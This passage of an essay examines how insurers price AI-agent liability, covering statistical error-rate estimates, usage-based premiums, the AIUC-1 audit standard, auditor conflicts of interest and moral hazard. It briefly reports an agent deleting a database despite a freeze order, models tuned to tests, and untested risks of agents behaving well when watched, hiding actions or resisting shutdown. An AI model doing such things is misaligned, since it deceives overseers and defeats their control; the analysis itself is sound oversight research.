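This is the "rule of three". After 1,000 clean chats, the error rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which is 60 times the rate in the example. At that rate the insurer would face 60 claims a year instead of one, and the formula would give a premium of about $5.2 million. Testers would need about 60,000 clean chats in a row to show that the rate is no worse than one in 20,000.

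Larger tests still leave a wide range of plausible premiums. If testers ran 200,000 chats and found ten harmful errors, the measured rate would match the example, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the measured one. The right premium could then be anywhere between about $41,000 and $159,000. Someone also has to judge the chats. An automated grader that wrongly flags one good chat in 1,000 would raise about 200 false alarms alongside the ten real errors.

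All of this assumes that the test chats resemble the real ones. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that a model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) depends on the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business context. Suppose that 5 percent of the company's customers write in a language the testers left out, and that the agent makes errors ten times as often with those customers. The real error rate would be 45 percent higher than the measured one.

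Developers can also tune a system to the test. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argues that current evaluation methods are not fit for underwriting, partly because the tests increasingly shape the models. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the broker's view that this can inflate published scores and make them a worse guide to real-world reliability. A customer could do the same on a smaller scale by fixing only the failures that the auditor is likely to look for.

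Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, is also worried about models that independent evaluators cannot access. His example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company made available only to selected partners out of concern about misuse. He expects insurers to charge extra for uncertainty in such cases. However, the UK's AI Security Institute did analyse Mythos and published its findings, according to Global Reinsurance.

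Finally, an audit describes one version of the agent at one time. According to an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson on Mondaq, model updates, new data and changes in users' behaviour can alter an AI system's results after launch. If the error rate in the invented example doubled a month after the audit, the expected loss for the year would nearly double, but the insurer would still have collected $86,400. Quarterly retests would limit how long such a change could go unnoticed.

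### Charging by use and monitoring the agent

Some of the uncertainty is about how much work the agent will do, which is much easier to measure than its error rate. In the invented example, the premium comes to 8.64 cents per chat. If the agent handled three million chats in the year, a fixed premium would bring the insurer only a third of what the formula requires. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Fintech & Financial services* proposes premiums that rise with each decision or API call (a request that the customer's software sends to the model). Trout and colleagues want foundation model providers to supply the counts, much as devices in commercial vehicles already report driving data to insurers. They add, citing anecdotal evidence from AIUC's partners, that use tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production.

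An insurer has to base the price on a unit of use that reflects risk. Model providers often count tokens, the fragments of words a model processes, but Trout and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models can use many times more tokens for slightly better answers. An agent that approves ten payments may well be a bigger risk than one that summarises ten thousand emails.

Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task from the log of what the agent did. Their method scores every action, giving the most weight to whether it can be undone, and combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. They tested it on simulated customers, ranging from analysts whose agents could only read data to firms whose agents ran financial operations. A single price for every customer of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, and low-risk customers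 overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. With log-based prices, the average difference fell to $569.

This comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers' own rules determined the losses as well as the prices. Their evidence from real logs is weaker. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the score had an AUC of 0.637, which means it would rank a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Xu and colleagues also argue that an insurer needs more data as the variety of things an agent can do grows. They conclude that insurers can use this method to price coverage for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, but not for an unrestricted general-purpose one.

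An insurer could also use logs to see when an agent starts to behave differently. Browne Jacobson expects continuous monitoring may become a minimum requirement, so that a customer without it would get a larger deductible, a lower limit or no policy. Useful records would include error rates, how often staff overrule the agent, and which version was running at the time of a loss. The firm also expects new disputes, because an insurer could use a gap in the logs or an ignored alert to contest a claim.

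Customers know this, and Proeve thinks it makes them reluctant to share data. He adds that insurers also have a reason not to look, because an insurer that discovers a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it can face a claim itself. He learned this at a cyber insurance firm where he worked. Trout and colleagues' plan to get the data from model providers would save everyone effort, but it wouldn't remove either side's fear.

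As evidence that monitoring is worthwhile, Trout and colleagues cite the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers, which pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. But they ranked the insurers by that same share, so some gap would appear even if the insurers differed only by luck. The gap did widen during the 2020 surge in ransomware attacks, which fits their view that careful underwriting helped.

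### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

AIUC has tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use, as road safety researchers do with deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues describe two indices, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as reports of abusive content and banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent, tokens processed, and business spending on models, with double weight on business spending. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023.

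Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without one or two of the series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This shows that no single source drives the result, but the check wouldn't reveal a bias shared by most of the sources. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database increasingly misses incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. There are only three yearly data points, several series have no figures for 2023, and most of the usage is by consumers rather than business agents. The incident index also mixes actual harms with misuse that a company blocked.

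The only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell only about 12 percent, although better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

Even if the 80 percent figure is right, incidents nearly quadrupled because use grew faster than safety improved. An insurer that based its premium on the customer's revenue could have collected roughly the same amount even though expected incidents had risen almost fourfold.

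Severity, the size of each loss, may be rising. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented with later wrongful-death suits and with Wolf River Electric's case against Google, in which Rosanes reports that Wolf River is seeking at least $110 million. They also cite research showing that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. The lawsuits are weak evidence of a trend because there are few of them, the $110 million is a demand rather than a court award, and Wolf River's complaint concerns a search feature, not an agent.

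Still, a few very large losses would make the price too low. If one claim in 500 in the invented example cost $5 million, the average claim would rise from $40,000 to about $50,000, and the premium should rise by a quarter. An insurer that receives one claim a year would probably go decades without seeing one that large.

### Do test scores change the price?

Most insurers do not price AI this way. According to Proeve, technology companies can buy ordinary E&O insurance with an AI clause from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox at a price based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without anyone assessing how the model behaves. Underwriters who do ask about AI mostly ask about governance, such as who approves a new system and whether a person oversees it. Proeve doubts that this is enough. Cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they required a second proof of identity at login, and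 by his account about half of those who said yes had not set it up properly.

Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask more about whether an agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how open-ended its work is. They also want underwriters to ask whether the staff in charge can explain basic precautions, such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of the following: read untrusted text, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. Questions about human oversight may become less informative as agents speed up. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

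A few insurers say they use tests. Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims*, quotes Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, as saying the company can "project out the probability of that model failing". Proeve reports that Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Fortune's coverage of AIUC's launch (2025) described pricing "that reflects how safe the system is", and Emil Bender Lassen, AIUC's standard lead, discussed how the standard drives insurance rates in Deploy Securely's *Insuring AI in an agentic future*. All of these statements come from sellers, and none gives two scores with the price charged for each.

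Munich Re's aiSure is the most likely exception, because an insurer probably can't price a performance guarantee without estimating how often the model will fall short, though such guarantees suit few agents.

The Insurance Services Office scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Trout and colleagues want something similar for agents. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration that an AI test result predicts how often losses occur and how much they cost. He conducts independent insurance audits, so he has some interest in greater demand for independent evidence.

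Such a demonstration would require many customers. Suppose 2 percent of customers with poor scores make a claim each year, compared with 1 percent of those with good scores. An insurer would need about 2,300 customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference within a year. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance "immaterial", so probably no insurer has that many. By the time one does, many of the agents it scored will be running on newer models.

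## What do the audit standards tied to insurance test, and who checks the auditors?

An insurer that cannot yet compare test scores with claims can still ask for proof that an agent has passed an audit. The standard most closely tied to insurance is AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025. AIUC certifies agents against the standard and sells cover for them through partner insurers. In July 2026, it sent the current text to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC's accompanying *Response to Consultation* discloses that the company has a commercial interest in third-party assurance.

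### The 51 requirements

The release of July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC has retired two more by merging them into others.

| Domain | Requirements | Main subjects | Outside tests each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customer data, leaks between customers, leaked passwords | None |
| Security | 10 | Prompt injection, access rights, unauthorised actions | One, on resistance to attack |
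| Safety | 12 | Harmful or off-topic output, testing before release | Three, on harmful output, off-topic output and other risks the company has listed |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented answers, unsafe tool calls | Two, on invented answers and on tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, approvals, logs, checks on suppliers | None |
| Society | 2 | Use of the agent for cyber attacks or for weapons of mass destruction | None |

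A tool call is the step in which an agent operates other software, for example to issue a refund. Only six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test the agent. Those six cover much of what an insurer would worry about, including invented refund rules and unauthorised payments. For most of the others, the company submits policies, software settings, logs and records of its own tests.

At least five requirements are optional: human review of risky output, monitoring of risk categories, ways for users to interrupt the agent, a quality management system, and documents describing how the system works. AIUC lists all the mandatory requirements in an online registry, and which ones apply also depends on what the agent can do. Aguardic, a vendor, described an earlier edition with 49 requirements and classed all those on data and privacy as mandatory and those on security as a mix of mandatory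 and optional.

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have. For tool calls, a company "should" limit the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log what it does. It "may" also require human approval before sensitive actions. A company could therefore meet the requirement with an agent that issues refunds on its own, as long as the refunds stay under the cap.

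According to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, most companies need four to eight weeks to complete the certification process. AIUC's staff first look for gaps and help the company close them, then AIUC runs the technical tests, and finally an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors review code, configuration and logs from the live product, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts (messages designed to make it misbehave). The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter.

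AIUC-1 contains no numerical pass mark. The closest it comes is in its requirement on accountability for changes, which lists a 10 percent shift in test performance as an example of a change that needs a manager's approval. It is also unclear what happens after a company fails a quarterly test. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC has published no grace period or repair procedure, and advises companies to ask their auditor. Mindgard sells continuous testing of AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but the gap is plausible in a standard about a year old.

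### One control, from the code to the policy

Under requirement D001, a company must have safeguards against hallucinated output. The company should check facts or flag doubtful answers, and validate its sources, for instance by requiring citations. It may also show users how confident the system is.

According to Prediction Guard (2026), which sells a tool for this purpose, AIUC requests "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" as evidence. An answer is grounded if a trusted source supports it. The invented firm with the customer-service agent could install a check that compares each draft answer about refunds with the firm's refund policy and blocks any answer the policy doesn't support. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy in the same reply that contradicted it, so a check like this might well have caught the error.

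The auditor can confirm from the code that the check exists and is switched on, but not how often it works. Prediction Guard itself calls grounding verification probabilistic. A check against an out-of-date policy page would also approve an out-of-date answer.

Requirement D002 fills part of this gap, because the firm must have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months. The experts choose their questions and methods with reference to the firm's own list of risks, written under another requirement, C001. AIUC currently acts as the outside expert. For example, its testers might ask 2,000 questions about refunds and find 40 wrong answers. The firm might then rewrite its instructions to the agent, and a second round might find four wrong answers. The firm must keep records of the scope, results and repairs.

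The published text doesn't show whether the firm would have passed with 40 wrong answers, or whether four is good enough. AIUC may well apply its own threshold, but insurers and customers cannot look it up. Under the published text, two agents could hold the same certificate even if one had ten times the error rate of the other.

After the auditor reports, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, want insurers to use audit reports to speed up underwriting. They also suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to make some standards a minimum requirement for cover. A certificate could work well enough for that purpose, since it would exclude firms with no safeguards at all, but it would be much less useful for setting a price. Expected loss rises in proportion to the error rate, so the agent with 40 wrong answers should cost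 about ten times as much to insure as the one with four. AIUC has the error counts because it runs the tests, but a rival insurer would need to get them from the customer.

The number of tests can also mislead. Mindgard puts AIUC's library at more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, but explains that this counts many versions of the same kinds of attack. Even if all 5,000 tested the same failure and the agent passed them all, the rule of three would allow a true failure rate of 3 in 5,000, or about one in 1,700. The harmful errors in the earlier pricing example occurred once in 20,000 chats, which is too rare for that many tests to rule out. Adversarial scenarios also mostly measure how well an agent resists deliberate attacks, rather than how often it misinforms ordinary customers.

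### A standard that changes every quarter

AIUC revises the standard quarterly. According to Mindgard, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents. Around the same time, AIUC also merged some requirements, including one on transparency reports that became part of the requirement on system documents, which is now optional.

The July release has two more requirements than the edition Aguardic described, one on data and one on security. Judging by their numbers, the new ones are A008 and B010, and both suit coding agents. A008 requires companies to guard against leaks of credentials, for example by scanning users' messages for passwords and keeping secret keys out of the code the agent writes. B010 covers the security of that code, and its suggested safeguards include confirming that a software package exists before the agent tells anyone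 to install it and avoiding packages whose names imitate popular ones. Neither requirement has its own quarterly outside test, although testers could include such failures in the general test of resistance to attack. The next quarterly revision is due in October 2026.

Frequent revision keeps the standard current with the products it covers. Without voice or coding controls, it would have been out of date almost immediately. But revision also makes it harder for insurers to learn from claims. If certified agents have fewer losses than uncertified ones in 2027, insurers will struggle to tell which controls helped, because the certified agents will have passed several different editions of the standard. AIUC recommends that financial firms record the version of the criteria used in each assessment, and insurers would be wise to do the same.

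### Do other standards require a measured result?

The other frameworks that companies use require less testing of the agent than AIUC-1 does. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an auditor examines whether the company has policies, assigns responsibility and manages its risks. Mindgard describes the standard as certifying an organisational process without testing any particular agent. A company with an unreliable agent could hold the certificate if it had documented the problem and was managing it properly.

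The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, is guidance. It offers no direct route to certification, so it has no passing score.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, runs a scheme called STAR for AI, based on a list of controls that comes with instructions for auditors. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell the auditor to determine whether technical audits such as red teaming are "formalized and documented", and whether the company has a way of tracking repairs. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for companies that build products on models, direct the auditor to examine how the company finds, assigns and fixes problems. These checks cover the company's process, so a company whose model did badly in red teaming could satisfy them if it had documented everything and followed up.

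AIUC-1 goes further than all of these because someone outside the company has to attack the agent and record what happens. AIUC does not publicly require a particular result or disclose its standard for passing, so whether AIUC-1 is much better than a documented process depends on how strict AIUC is in private.

### What the tests leave out

The Society domain has two requirements. F001 covers use of the agent for cyber attacks, and F002 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (Mindgard describes the domain as covering bias and harm to particular groups, which does not match the text.) For both requirements, a company must "implement or document" guardrails and should have test results from the foundation model developer. Monitoring for such misuse in the company's own product is optional.

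An AIUC-1 audit therefore funds no new testing of severe misuse. If fifty companies build agents on the same model, all fifty can submit the same results from the developer's tests of its own model. An auditor might notice if the results were missing, but the audit gives nobody a reason to check whether they are correct.

The underlying model receives little other attention. The requirement on suppliers has companies check how the model provider handles data, security and compliance, but not reliability. AIUC has a reasonable argument for concentrating on the finished product. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, it points out that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control, because so much depends on the tools and permissions the company has added. But testing one deployment reveals little about a defect that the model carries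 into thousands of others. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now, because insurers cannot insure them. If insurers did so, their policies would exclude the same model failures that the audits largely leave untested.

None of the 51 requirements covers loss of control, such as an agent that behaves well because it has noticed a test, hides what it is doing, or resists being switched off. The closest ones deal with unauthorised actions. They are worth having and would apply to an agent that exceeded its permissions for any reason. But a tester who tries forbidden tool calls for a few days is looking for weak permissions, and finding hidden goals would take different work.

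In AIUC-1, the requirement that users can pause, stop or redirect the system is optional. Companies must have plans for failures, and AIUC gives the ability to freeze the system as an example, but no requirement obliges anyone to test the freeze. The same month, AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that staff should be able to pause an agent and that somebody should test whether the intervention works. That advice was for financial firms, some of which run riskier agents than most, but AIUC-1 is meant for products like Replit's agent, which deleted a database after an order to freeze changes.

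AIUC also advises testing agents that interact with one another. The standard has controls for securing the connections between agents but does not require testing how a group of them behaves.

A company also decides what the audit covers. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who also teaches at the SANS Institute, notes in his independent assessment, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore chooses which product to certify, and with which tools and data. A buyer may see a certificate for a company's support chatbot and assume that it also applies to its payment agent. Zeltser warns that a report on "the agent", with no model version or list of tools, probably does not cover what the buyer uses.

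He also tells buyers to look closely at the Safety and Society domains, where he thinks documents alone can satisfy a requirement. He is clearly right about Society. His view seems too harsh on Safety, which has three of the six outside tests in the current text, although the company's own list of risks still shapes what the testers look for.

### Who accredits the auditors

Recognised accreditation authorities oversee the bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001*. When Schellman applied for accreditation, the American authority, ANAB, watched it carry out audits. The process lasted from February to about the end of September, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. BSI (2026), the British standards body, announced in March that it had accreditation from ANAB and from the British and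 Dutch authorities. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what ISO 42001 auditors must know. BSI presents it as a response to a shortage of qualified auditors and to doubts about independence, since AI developers provide many of the assurance services sold in Britain.

AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and BSI offers to audit companies' policies and operational controls under the scheme (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). These are established firms with reputations in other kinds of auditing, which probably provides some assurance. But if one of them became careless, only AIUC, which also issues the certificates, would have formal power to act. It would have the same power over an auditor whose strictness was driving customers away.

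The vendor chooses the auditor, usually a firm that wants to be hired again the next year. Zeltser, who has written for years about SOC 2, the usual security audit for American software companies, says that competition between audit firms and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened its credibility. He expects the same pressure on these audits. Trout and colleagues seem to accept that accreditation needs work, because they recommend that advisory bodies build accreditation programmes for third-party auditors.

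Another problem is that AIUC checks its own work. According to Schellman, AIUC's team helps the customer fix its gaps and then tests the result. Schellman says it acts "as an independent assessor only" and gives no advice, but this rule does not bind AIUC. Some companies that contributed to the standard are also potential customers for certificates. Mindgard lists ElevenLabs among the contributors, and ElevenLabs was the first company to be certified. Companies that run voice agents know a lot about how those agents fail, but they also have an interest in requirements they already meet.

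### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. According to Zeltser, security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be inflated.

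AIUC's founders answer that a rating agency lost nothing directly when a bond failed, whereas AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused claims. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear.

AIUC seems to carry very little of the insured risk directly. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, writes that AIUC is a managing general agent, not a licensed insurer, and that a partner issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a London insurer, as one such partner. AIUC's chief executive likewise said of the ElevenLabs policy that established insurers carry the risk. AIUC keeps a commission, which may include an extra amount when claims are low. It may also hold a small share of the risk, but neither account mentions one.

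Suppose AIUC earns a 15 percent commission, or $22,500, on the invented policy with a $150,000 premium and a $5 million limit. If the certified agent then causes a loss that uses up the whole limit, the partner insurer pays $5 million and AIUC pays nothing, though it might lose its extra commission for the year. If AIUC had kept a tenth of the risk, it would owe $500,000, more than twenty times its commission on the policy.

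AIUC's larger stake is its relationship with its insurance partner. An insurer that lost money on AIUC's customers would raise its prices, demand stricter tests or leave, and without a partner AIUC has no insurance to sell. The partner also has a strong reason to examine the standard before it commits its money. The partner is probably the strongest check in the system, but a slow one. Liability claims can take years to settle and a certificate lasts only 12 months, so AIUC could sign up many customers before anyone knew how the early ones had turned out.

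Certificates also go to companies that never buy the insurance. Mindgard says a company may buy the cover after certification. When an uninsured company's certified agent fails, no partner insurer pays and AIUC's commission is unaffected. The founders' argument applies only to customers with both a certificate and insurance, and AIUC does not appear to have published how many there are. If most customers want the certificate to reassure their own buyers, as Zeltser's advice to vendors suggests, AIUC is in a similar position to the rating agencies when it certifies them.

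AIUC's need to grow also gives it a reason to be lenient. It is a young, investor-funded company that needs certified agents both for income and for the claims data that would make its pricing credible, and a very strict standard would leave it with few customers. But a scandal in the first two years could destroy the brand, since a startup has less of an established reputation to protect it than an old audit firm. It would be easier to judge which pressure is stronger if AIUC published how many applicants fail, though that number may be close to zero even if nobody was lenient, because its staff help applicants close their gaps before the final audit.

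AIUC advises the Financial Stability Board that a bank may rely on outside assurance if, among other conditions, the scope, testing methods, findings and any conflicts of interest are transparent. It adds that reliance on a few assurance providers can become a source of "correlated false confidence". The transparency conditions are a fair test of AIUC's own arrangement, which meets them only in part. In the same document's statement of interest, AIUC discloses its work on the standard, the tests and the certificates, as well as its commercial interest in outside assurance, but does not mention that it sells insurance. It has published its requirements in full, but not its findings.

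### What outsiders learn after an audit

The certified company receives a certificate and an audit report. AIUC's account of the process does not mention publishing the report or the scores, so a buyer has to get them from the vendor. Zeltser suggests also asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A large bank can insist on seeing these documents before it signs a contract, but a small business probably can't, and a member of the public dealing with the agent has no contract to negotiate.

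It is difficult to find out whether a certified agent has failed. Zeltser's assessment names no such case. Under AIUC-1, a company must plan how to tell its customers about serious failures, but it doesn't have to report them publicly or to AIUC. An insured company would tell its insurer when it made a claim, but the insurer would normally keep that private. A public list of certified agents, with the date and scope of each audit and any later incidents, would let outsiders compare certified products with others. It would also help insurers who do not work with AIUC decide whether to trust the certificate.

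## When does insurance make a company test more, and when less?

A company with an audit certificate might have tested its agent anyway, and an insured company might test less than before because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Whether insurance increases testing therefore depends on how much the same company would have tested without it.

### A firm with no insurance

Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. For $2 million a year, the firm could test the agent and fix the problems it finds, which would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall by 0.5 percent of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, so for society the testing and repairs are worth more than twice their cost.

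The firm's own assets are worth $100 million, so its victims cannot collect more than that, even if a court awards more. The test therefore saves the firm only 0.5 percent of $100 million, or $500,000, and the firm skips it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it could not pay the damages it might owe. If it could pay the whole $1 billion, testing would save it $5 million, so it would test.

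Trout, whose employer AIUC sells AI insurance, describes two complications. One is that a firm with few assets pays for its precautions partly with money that victims would otherwise collect, so they cost the firm less. The effect is tiny when accidents are rare. In this example it raises the firm's gain from $500,000 to about $510,000.

The more important complication is that a firm that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits. If the owners value the business at $500 million because they expect it to grow, and an accident would destroy it, the test saves them $2.5 million a year and they will pay for it without any insurance. But the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout draws on, found that firms more likely to fail through poor profits than through an accident take even less care than the judgment-proof example suggests. A startup that expects to run out of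 cash next year has little reason to spend $2 million to prevent an accident that probably won't happen before then.

### Adding a policy

Now suppose the firm buys liability insurance at a premium equal to the claims the insurer expects to pay, with nothing added for expenses or profit. The premium can depend on whether the firm runs the test, or it can be flat, meaning the same either way.

| Insurance | Yearly saving on the premium | Yearly saving on the firm's own losses | Total | Does the firm run the $2 million test? |
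|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $50 million limit, price depends on the test | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $0.75 million | No |
| $50 million limit, flat price | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $1 billion limit, price depends on the test | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | Yes |
| $1 billion limit, flat price | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

With the $50 million limit, the test lowers the premium from $500,000 to $250,000. The firm still saves $500,000 on its own expected losses, because a $1 billion accident would take all its assets even after the insurer had paid. The total saving of $750,000 is much less than the test's $2 million cost. Even a test that removed the risk completely would save the firm only $1.5 million, so the firm would not buy it at that price.

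With the $1 billion limit, testing cuts the premium from $10 million to $5 million, so the firm runs the test. A flat premium gives it no such reason, and flat cover of $1 billion also removes the small reason it had before, since it no longer loses anything in an accident. This is moral hazard, and it reduces testing most at careful firms. The owners who valued their business at $500 million would have tested without insurance, but they stop once they have flat cover because an accident no longer threatens the business.

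The general rule is short. Let d be the reduction in the yearly chance of harm, L the policy limit, s the share of its savings that the insurer passes on in a lower premium, and E what the firm would still lose after the insurer had paid. Each year the firm gains

d × (s × L + E).

If the insurer passes on all its savings, the firm breaks even on the test with a policy limit of $300 million. If the insurer passes on half, the limit has to be $600 million. With a $1 billion limit, the insurer has to pass on at least 40 percent. The policy limit and the premium's response to testing therefore cap how much testing lower premiums can pay for.

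The firm has no reason to buy the $1 billion policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose $1 million a year (1 percent of its $100 million), but with the policy it would pay $5 million in premiums and $2 million for the test. The $50 million policy is worth nothing to the firm in this accident, because the money goes to the victims and the firm still loses everything. It might buy the smaller policy to cover lesser accidents or to satisfy a client. Trout concludes that only a legal requirement would make a judgment-proof firm buy cover for the liabilities it cannot pay.

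### What the insurer can do about moral hazard

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven kinds of tool that insurers use: risk-based pricing, underwriting, contract design, claims management, loss-prevention advice, research and education, and work with public regulators. Most of those relevant to testing have a limited effect on a firm with few assets.

A $10 million deductible on the $1 billion policy would raise the firm's financial incentive to test by $50,000 a year. The deductible can't usefully exceed the firm's $100 million of assets, and at that level the firm has the same $500,000 incentive it had without insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers work well as regulators, say a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its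 size suggests, citing an experiment on patients' use of medical care under health insurance. That experiment is an uncertain guide to how firms test software.

Monitoring lets the insurer base the price on what the firm does. Without it, the firm could promise to test and collect the $5 million discount without spending the $2 million on testing. Much of the cost of monitoring, though, does not depend on the size of the policy. If checking the firm's testing cost $400,000 a year, it would be worthwhile on the $1 billion policy, where testing avoids $5 million of expected claims, but not on the $50 million policy, where testing avoids $250,000. Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

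An insurer can also refuse to cover a firm that has not tested. The firm then stands to lose the full value of being insured, which can be much larger than any discount. If a contract worth $3 million a year in profit requires insurance, the firm will pay for the $2 million test and the $250,000 premium. This is the only way a small policy could lead to an expensive test. But the insurer would have little reason to insist on the test, since it would reduce expected claims by only $250,000.

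Finally, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the firm broke a promise to test. With the $50 million policy, this threat gives the firm no reason to test, because it loses all its assets whether or not the insurer pays, and a refusal would hurt only the victims. With the $1 billion policy at a flat price, an untested firm would risk its $100 million, an expected loss of $1 million a year, which is still less than the cost of the test. The threat would persuade the owners with a $500 million business to test, because their expected loss would be $5 million a year.

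### The debate over regulation by insurance

Everyone in the debate agrees that insurers try to limit moral hazard. They disagree about whether insurers usually go further and reduce harm below what it would be without insurance. Trout calls such a reduction a net regulatory effect, and an increase a net hazard effect.

Ben-Shahar and Logue are the best-known optimists. Their main argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* is that, in many fields, private insurers are better than government regulators at collecting the information needed to set standards, check conduct and set penalties. A condensed version for the Cato Institute adds that government regulators "are not paid for performance". Under the $1 billion policy with a responsive price, no official needs to know that the test is worth $5 million, because the insurer loses money if it gets the figure wrong.

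Baker and Swedloff add that a firm may learn that a test matters when its insurer offers a discount for it, so people who want to avoid claims might take more care with insurance than without. This is perhaps the best argument for policies with small limits, since a firm can learn as much from a $10,000 discount as from a $5 million one. But Baker and Swedloff think insurers' prices are credible partly because insurers can check them against claims. AI insurers have few claims to learn from, so for now their discounts are closer to expert opinion. Baker and Swedloff also described their article as a framework for research they had only begun, and did not claim to have measured a reduction in harm.

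Abraham and Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of what people call regulation by insurers is damage control, because an insurer that prevents some of the losses its own policy would have caused has not made anyone safer. The owners of the $500 million business, for example, test when they have no insurance, stop when they have flat cover, and start again if the insurer monitors them and charges for untested agents. An observer would see an insurer persuading its customer to test, but the owners test no more than they did before they bought a policy. AI insurers' claims for their audits have the same problem, because the number of audits an insurer requires shows little about its effect unless someone also knows what its customers would have done otherwise.

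The objection is weaker for judgment-proof firms, which would not have tested anyway. According to Trout, even sceptics accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm and that specialised insurers can be good at reducing it; the disagreement is over how common this is. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, written before he joined AIUC, concedes that insurers' standard tools reduce moral hazard without eliminating it. To do better, insurers would have to fund safety research, enforce their own safety codes or lobby for stricter laws. Competition between insurers hinders all three, and customers may resent the codes.

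Insurance could also lead to less testing, because an insurer pays for legal liability, and a firm can reduce its liability without reducing harm. If a firm finds a fault in testing, releases the agent anyway and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyer can use the test report as evidence. Trout cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about security failures hidden. An AI insurer that did the same might prefer a customer with fewer test reports, or with reports that no court will see.

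Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a firm usually escapes liability if it followed normal practice in its industry, so its insurer also has less reason to want testing. If courts held the firm in the example liable for only 40 percent of such accidents, the $1 billion insurer would save $2 million a year from the test instead of $5 million, and the largest discount it could afford would only equal the cost of the test. A single insurer covering a whole industry might even prefer to keep the standard of normal practice low, because raising it would make more of its customers liable. Trout thinks this would depend on several things, including how high and how unpredictable the losses were.

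### Product failures and harm to outsiders

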